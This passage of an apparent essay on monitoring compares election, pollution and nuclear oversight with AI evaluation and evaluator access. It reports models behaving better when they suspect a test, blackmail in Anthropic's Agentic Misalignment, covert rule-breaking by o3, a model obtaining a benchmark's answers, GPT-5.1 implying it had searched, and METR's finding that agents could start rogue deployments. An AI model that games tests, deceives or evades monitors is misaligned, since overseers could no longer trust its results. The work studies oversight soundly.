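A later experiment, during Ghana's 2012 elections, found that displacement depends on local politics. *Electoral fraud or violence* reports that observers reduced fraud and violence at the polling stations they watched, but that where one party dominated, it used its local network to move fraud to other stations. In competitive districts, fraud fell even at stations without an observer, according to EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*. Displacement is therefore likely to be greatest where the monitored party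 controls many alternative sites and few rivals are present to object.

### What unpredictable timing can cure

Counties could plan around the air monitors because the EPA had published the monitoring dates. If nobody knew the dates in advance, a county would have to cut pollution every day or risk being monitored on a day when pollution was high. Zou notes that this would be difficult in practice, because some staff must know the schedule to prepare and collect the filters, and local governments that help polluters coordinate might pass it on. More frequent monitoring may also help. At sites that monitored one day in three, the difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

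Unannounced visits stop helping once people notice the observer. Hospital auditors arrive without notice, but staff reach for the hand rub when they see them. Interviews in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* describe a nurse walking into a room to warn colleagues that auditors had come. Some hospitals used unfamiliar students as auditors, but staff soon worked out who they were. Similarly, a fishing captain who learns an hour before departure that he must take an observer can still fish differently for the whole trip.

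Unpredictable visits also don't prevent displacement. The observers in Ghana came unannounced, but party agents only needed to learn that one had arrived and that another centre was open nearby.

A monitor can avoid much of this by recording everything and deciding afterwards what to review. The skippers in British Columbia knew that the cameras filmed every haul, but not which tenth a reviewer would watch, so they could not save their good behaviour for the reviewed hauls. They could still act outside the camera's view, and the method fails if the monitored party can switch off the instrument. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns when pollution was likely to be high. They found clusters of monitors that showed such signs in 14 metropolitan areas.

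### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Unlike the people in the cases above, who changed their own conduct, Volkswagen built the change into its product. Regulators tested new cars on laboratory rollers, using a fixed, published sequence of speeds. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this test from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure, ran the emission controls fully during it, and reduced their effect on the road. Testing on surprise dates would have made no difference, because the software detected the test itself.

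Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars, and they published the results in May 2014. They connected a portable gas analyser to each car's exhaust pipe and drove through cities, on motorways and in the mountains. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, so neither the instrument nor ordinary driving could easily explain the Volkswagens' results.

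The road measurements showed that the cars behaved differently than in the laboratory, but not why. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions still too high. Volkswagen admitted that its software caused the difference only in September 2015, 16 months after the road results came out and after regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Since 2017 the European Union has required road tests for new types of car in addition to the laboratory test.

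### How an AI company can respond

An AI company can submit a different version of its model for testing than the one it releases, so test results can differ from ordinary use even if the model doesn't detect the test. In April 2025, Meta entered its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and labelled it experimental, and it reached second place. The version that developers could download later ranked 32nd. Meta had disclosed that the versions differed, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. Anyone who chose the downloadable version because of the earlier ranking got a different model from the one visitors had judged.

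A company could also prepare for a monitor's visit. Transluce's six-week pilot inside OpenAI has a known start and length, much like the EPA's calendar. During those weeks, managers might give safety staff more time or put off a risky training run, without intending to deceive anyone. If Transluce could obtain OpenAI's internal records from before and after the pilot, it could check for this as Zou did, by comparing those periods with the six weeks. It could compare how often managers overrode a safety alert, or how many days of testing a model received before release.

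If a system is publicly available, the monitor can pose as a customer. Suppose it tests a retailer's refund agent by sending 400 claims through an account the retailer knows is the monitor's, and 400 matching claims through ordinary accounts. If the agent refuses 8% of the first group and 14% of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the monitor should ask how the retailer treats the two kinds of account. Volkswagen's cars failed a similar comparison, between their emissions on laboratory rollers and on the road. A monitor would probably need a regulator's permission to submit invented claims.

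### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if its developer never intended it to. It may recognize a test because test scenarios are often tidier than real life and its training data includes a great deal of text about AI testing.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the actual test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored 92%. Both did better on transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than on transcripts of a chat. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026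 concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a monitor only if the model then acts differently, and there is some evidence that models do. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant at an invented company and learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider in its reasoning whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This comparison doesn't prove that the belief changed the behaviour, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random. A model already disinclined to blackmail might also have been more likely to call the scenario a test.

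OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research produced stronger evidence in 2025. They trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. In tests, the share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning, and more common when they reduced it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

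Developers now report signs that their own models recognise tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 states that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. That figure excludes any recognition the model did not put in writing. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that they associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved more often in some cases. This suggests that the results without suppression were somewhat too favourable.

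By February 2026, Apollo Research had tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misconduct. However, according to Anthropic's system card, the model mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Tests of ability can also be distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing how well Opus 4.6 could find obscure facts on the web. On two of the 1,266 questions, the model suspected it was being tested, identified the test, and obtained the answers to it. Two questions hardly change the score, but a reader who saw only the score would not have known this had happened.

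None of this shows that models want to deceive their testers. A model may refuse to blackmail someone in a test simply because it thinks the person is fictional. Either way, the monitor can no longer use the test result to predict what the model will do with a real customer.

### What records of ordinary use add

Sessions with real customers include details that invented tests leave out, such as lost parcels, spelling mistakes and half-finished complaints. If the monitor chooses which sessions to read only after they end, nothing in a session can indicate that someone will read it.

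A rough calculation shows how much this helps even when a few tests are mixed into the traffic. A model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability might recognise about 75% of tests and mistake about 25% of real sessions for tests. If one session in a hundred were a test, only about 3% of the sessions it flagged would be tests. If the model behaved better whenever it suspected a test, it would mostly be doing so with real customers.

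*Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI has used ordinary conversations to examine models before release. Researchers removed identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted the last reply, and had a new model write its own. Models took these conversations for tests much less often than they did conventional evaluations. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information, a fault nobody had thought to test for. The method is harder to apply to agents. Replaying a refund, for example, requires a simulated payment service, and an unconvincing simulation could make the session look like a test.

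Records of ordinary use also have weaknesses. A model may suspect that a real session is a test and change its behavior. Extra caution would not hurt the customer, but the model might also take a risk with a real payment because it thought the money was imaginary. The company can still treat recorded customers better than unrecorded ones. People who know that their employer logs its chatbot can also move their questions to a private account, as party agents in Ghana moved their buses away from observers.

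Ordinary use also contains few of the situations that worry evaluators most. An agent that handles a million refund sessions a month may never have a reason to threaten anyone, so its good record would reveal little about what it would do if given a reason. Monitors still need invented scenarios to test that, and they should report how often the model appeared to recognise that the scenarios were invented.

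## Access: what the monitor may see, ask and publish

The companies that run an AI system hold the records of its ordinary use, so a monitor can read them only if a company agrees or a law requires it. The same condition applies to examining the model's internal workings, reading the company's documents and questioning its staff. Access covers what the monitor may see, ask, test and publish, and a company can allow one of these while restricting another. For example, it may show an evaluator an unreleased model but forbid the evaluator to publish anything about it.

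### Five kinds of access

The table lists five kinds of access to the retailer's refund agent, with one claim the monitor could check under each and one it could not.

| Access | What the monitor gets | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The same service as any customer | The agent accepts a clear photograph of a torn coat | Wrongful refusals are rare among real customers |
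| Deeper queries | Thousands of test questions, older versions, the model with its safety filters off | The filters, and not only the model's training, stop it revealing addresses | No untried wording would make it reveal one |
| Internals and reasoning | The model's full written reasoning and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer | The reason the agent gave a customer also appears in its reasoning | The retailer corrected the fault once it knew |
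| Usage records | Real sessions, or data about them | The agent quoted the current returns policy in 99% of refusals | Managers did not know about the other 1% |
| Documents and staff | Policies, internal messages, test results, interviews | The developer delayed a release when its own rules required it | The model will treat next month's customers well |

A monitor can have some of these kinds of access without the others. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, can question employees and read internal documents but cannot see customers' data.

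Outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get limited model access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a company and its evaluator can disagree about what the code requires.

Deeper access helps with some questions much more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, then measured its performance on three tasks:

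- **Fairness.** The auditor estimated how far a model's average predictions for two groups of people differed. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the model's internals.
- **Manipulation.** The auditor had to notice when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Here the internals were decisive.
- **Lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Seeing one layer of the model's internal computations brought most of the benefit. With kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, seeing more layers didn't always help.

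The fairness and manipulation tasks used small models built for the experiment, and all the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which a real evaluator often lacks. The results still suggest that a monitor should ask for more test claims if she wants to know whether the refund agent refuses one group of customers more often. They also suggest that she needs access to the model's internals if she suspects the retailer is sending her answers from another system.

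Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The company wrote that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

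Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model's network). Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

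Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Few evaluators will get these terms. Reuters describes three tiers:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
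- At the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- METR's tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the middle tier.

An unfavourable report on biological weapons could therefore go unpublished, unlike an unfavourable report by METR. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

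These terms resulted from a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that developers disclose redactions and limits on access.

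### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to the announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

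Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, collected the terms that each organisation published:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried this in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can choose its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing its scope.
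- **Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from independent monitoring, because the company is there mainly to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

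The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are most specific.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Secret action by models against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
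| Models and records | Internal systems, much as for Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages its employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
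| Information withheld | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything outside the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Its own report, but nothing about internal-only models |
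| Redaction | Required in narrow categories; METR can object publicly | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluator's team. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic. If evaluators published how many people the company had rejected and on which grounds, readers could judge whether this was happening.

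Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that managers made an automated monitor less sensitive to speed up a training run. Under the rule about employees' statements, Apollo cannot publish this on the employee's word alone. It can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation that the statement is true, or look for the change in the monitor's records and publish what it finds there. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its own conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if the proof is in records that Apollo cannot see.

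A stricter rule bars Transluce from publishing anything about internal-only models, at least one of which its team will examine. If that model deceived its testers, Transluce would include this in its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but could not mention it in the public version. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. It will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know where some of the gaps are.

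### Little access to what customers experience

OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The break-in at Hugging Face showed how serious incidents during internal use can be, but none of these agreements centres on how systems behave towards the public. Transluce's transcripts come from training and evaluation runs, METR's records at OpenAI come from a single training run, and Anthropic withholds customer data from its embedded team.

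If the refund agent ran on a model from either company, these evaluators might find that the model tends to invent policies when it is unsure. But they could not tell how many shoppers had lost money as a result. To find that out, a monitor would need an agreement with the retailer.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Access to Slack matters too, because old messages show what employees wrote to one another when a problem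 arose, including things they may not remember or be willing to tell an outsider in an interview.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomed the choice of organisations and the work they will do.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

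Her statement may be true, but access can be sensitive without being like an employee's. An employee can usually ask a colleague a question without the company's permission. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. On the terms announced in November, therefore, OpenAI has not kept the pledge. It could still do so, since it calls these agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI has a stronger case that it is meeting the White House Accord, which set no level of access.

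### The three dismissals

The terms for talking to staff matter more because OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks earlier. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's and Balesni's accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual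 property, which he denied. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's statement of 9 October. OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would help.

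Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not identified the information involved, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that early reports did not name the organisation that received it. The researchers may have shared something they should not have, even if in good faith. OpenAI may also have applied its policy more strictly to people who criticised it.

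Other employees do not know which disclosures led to the three losing their jobs, so they cannot tell what is safe to say to an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this problem, without revealing anything about the three, by publishing a list of what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone for sharing what is on it.

### What METR has published

An evaluator can publish a good deal on voluntary terms, as METR has shown. In February and March 2026, it assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's full written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company monitored its agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents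 running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to stop.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them and made some minor edits in response.

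METR openly describes two weaknesses in the terms. A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had been involved. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but could not have known if a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

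METR adds that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, but it stands by its conclusions. This is a stronger disclosure than most evaluators make. Because of these omissions, the absence of a criticism from the report is weak evidence that METR had none.

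METR has also published findings unfavorable to a company. The section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automated AI research relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model. METR (2026) reviewed that section and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

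Since the embedded team arrived at Anthropic, METR has published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year by then, so these reviews are weak evidence of what the new access adds.

In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March and had also found several vulnerabilities. An outsider with access only to the companies' public products could not have tested these systems.

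### The companies' reasons for limiting access

AI companies say they restrict evaluators mainly because rivals might learn their secrets, attackers might steal information, and users have a right to privacy. All three reasons are legitimate, but each justifies only some of the restrictions.

Secrets could reach rivals because the same few evaluators work for several companies. METR has had non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same year. A company can reduce this risk by separating the evaluator's teams, as Anthropic has done, and by requiring a waiting period before the evaluator's staff work for a competitor. It can also let evaluators read documents on its premises without taking copies. With these precautions, commercial secrecy is a weak reason to stop an evaluator from asking whether managers followed a safety rule, because the answer would rarely help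 a competitor build a better model.

The difficult cases involve facts that are both commercially valuable and important to safety. A source told Reuters that such information was a key sticking point between evaluators and companies. Suppose a company found a way to make its models cheaper by having them reason in a form that people cannot read. The method would be a trade secret, but it would also prevent anyone from monitoring the model by reading its reasoning. A narrower restriction would let the evaluator study the method but publish only its conclusion that written reasoning was no longer a reliable safeguard. Even that would give competitors a hint, and both the company and the public would have to give something up.

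An outside evaluator can make redactions more credible by reviewing the passages that readers cannot see. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed whether the redactions were justified.

Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies usually address this risk by having evaluators work in their offices on company computers, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do. Security is then a less convincing reason to deny evaluators tools that ordinary employees use, such as Slack. The company could give them access only to the channels where staff discuss safety and incidents.

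Publishing a weakness in a company's safeguards could also help an attacker. Delaying publication would deal with this better than a permanent ban, because the company could fix the weakness first. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors provide for such delays. A delay could also replace the ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce could report a problem after the company had released the model or stopped using it. Alternatively, it could describe the problem immediately without identifying the model.

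Privacy is the best reason for withholding customers' conversations, which may include medical questions, addresses and the secrets of businesses that never agreed to outside review. It doesn't justify withholding test results, employees' discussions of a safety decision, or training records that contain no customer data. A company could share some conversations without violating anyone's privacy by asking users for permission or removing identifying details. But people who give permission may use AI differently from those who refuse, and removing names often isn't enough. A complaint about a coat that arrived torn on the morning of a named person's funeral could identify the family even without the customer's name.

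### Summaries in place of conversations

Another way to protect users is to let researchers ask questions about conversations without reading them. The company's software analyses the conversations and gives the researchers only totals and general patterns. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot of this kind at Anthropic, which used conversations from April and May 2026. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers never received raw transcripts.

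Observers with this access could answer questions that the embedded evaluators cannot, such as how often people ask Claude for medical advice or what kinds of programming work they give it. But the pilot covered only the free and paid plans for individuals. It excluded conversations from Team and Enterprise plans and from the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A refund agent built on Claude would normally use the API, so its conversations with customers would not appear in the data.

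Totals can also hide mistakes in the analysis. Suppose an AI model checks 250,000 conversations for a fault that occurs in 250 of them, or 0.1%. It flags 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The researchers would receive a total of about 2,720 and conclude that the fault occurred in 1.1% of conversations, eleven times the true rate. Anyone who read a few dozen of the flagged conversations would notice that most did not contain the fault, but the researchers cannot read them. They could ask the company to add conversations whose correct labels are known before the analysis, or to let one approved person check a small sample on its premises.

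Summaries are useful for studying common uses, but they can also hide the rare failures that matter most to a safety monitor. To prevent researchers from identifying individuals, an analysis system may omit any group below a minimum size. If the minimum were 50, ten conversations in which the refund agent revealed an address would not appear in the results. Some systems instead add a small random number to each total. A number that is usually between minus 10 and plus 10 barely changes a total of 30,000 but makes a total of three meaningless.

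The company also learns what the researchers are looking for, because it has to run their queries. An evaluator who suspected the company of ignoring a particular fault would have to reveal that suspicion to get an answer.

### The right of access under the Digital Services Act

All these arrangements depend on a company's consent. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives outsiders a legal right of access to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

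Article 37 requires each of these services to have an independent audit at least once a year. The service must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. It pays the auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did, but the Act adds some protection for their independence. Auditors cannot have sold the service other work related to the audit in the previous year, and nobody can audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. The service can remove confidential information from the public version of the report but must send the full version to the authorities, whereas Transluce's unredacted report will go to a committee within OpenAI's structure.

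Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of people who saw them. The second lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society. A national regulator approves the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to answer the research question, and the regulator decides.

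This procedure deals with the same concerns that AI companies raise. AI companies judge their own objections, but Article 40 gives that decision to someone else.

The Act's record so far is mixed. Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, but the detailed rules for researchers requesting internal data took effect only in October 2025. Enforcement has been slow even for public data. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data, more than two years after X's duties under the Act began. A legal right of access can therefore take years to produce any data, which would be a serious weakness in monitoring AI models that developers replace every few months.

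The Act also covers AI chatbots only in part. It applies to an AI feature inside a designated service, such as the chatbot Grok within X, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's use there in January 2026. A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify, because the Act applies to services that spread users' content to the public or search the web, and a private conversation with a chatbot does neither. ChatGPT has a search feature, and OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the strictest duties begin only four months after the Commission designates a service, and at the start of 2026 it was still considering whether to designate this one. The retailer's refund agent would almost certainly remain outside the Act no matter how many customers it refused.

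Courts can also force a company to disclose information. In the week that OpenAI announced its four agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. In such a lawsuit, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and a judge rules on the company's objections. This gives the state deeper access to staff and documents than any of the four assessors has, but only after the damage has occurred, and much of what its lawyers learn may stay confidential.

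## Custody: who holds the record and who can change it

Custody is control over a record between the event and its review. Even a court order gives a monitor only the records that still exist, in whatever condition the company kept them. A monitor may read every line of a retailer's refund log and still be unable to show that the log is complete or unaltered.

A record can go wrong in five ways before a reviewer sees it.

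| Failure | For the refund agent | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Never made | The logging software was off for an afternoon | The payment company's records for that afternoon |
| Overwritten | The system keeps 30 days of sessions, and a customer complains on day 40 | The date of the oldest surviving session |
| Deleted | Someone removes the sessions in which the agent revealed addresses | Missing session numbers |
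| Edited | Someone changes the reason for a refusal from "photograph too dark" to "returned too late" | A copy made before the change |
| Selectively supplied | The retailer gives the monitor 500 sessions that it picked itself | A random sample that the monitor draws from a full list |

Several of these can happen without bad intent, and they can look alike from outside. If an afternoon's records are missing, the monitor may not be able to tell whether the software crashed or a manager deleted the file.

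### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have the most developed answer to this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Most of the time no inspector is present, so on each visit the agency needs evidence of what has happened since the last one. It calls an unbroken account of the material between inspections "continuity of knowledge".

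Suppose inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh and test the uranium in a steel container and record 10 kilograms. They thread a wire through the lid and close it with a numbered seal. The traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of marks inside, which the agency photographs beforehand, so a replacement would not match. The IAEA's safeguards glossary treats checking a seal as a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering. If the seal is intact a year later, the original measurement still holds and nobody needs to open the container. If it is broken, the inspectors have to measure again and ask why. The IAEA checked about 27,900 seals in 2021.

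Cameras cover places where staff need to move things, such as a workshop or a storage pond. The agency's cameras sit in sealed housings and add a digital signature to each image, which makes the images hard to replace later. The country can still switch off a camera or cut a wire, since the equipment is on its territory, but it would be much harder to do so without the agency noticing.

At some fuel plants, the operator also sends its production data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time. Inspectors arrive at random and at short notice to compare the data with what is in the plant. Like the skippers in British Columbia, the operator commits to its figures before it knows which ones anyone will check.

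### Iran since the cameras came down

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States withdrew in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept running, but the recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seals, and inspectors could not use them unless Iran returned to the agreement. The agency could service the equipment, which it had to do at least every three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*.

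The first gap came within months. In June 2021, a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was reportedly attacked. Iran then removed four cameras. Some equipment was damaged and data were lost. The IAEA installed new cameras in December, but according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), it could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in between.

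In June 2022, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that all 27 cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement would be removed. The agency stored the first cameras removed, with their recordings, under seal. It thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were reinstalled within three to four weeks, but they were not. By September, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would also have to establish how complete and accurate the earlier recordings were, as The Jewish Press (2022) reported. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, their main components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

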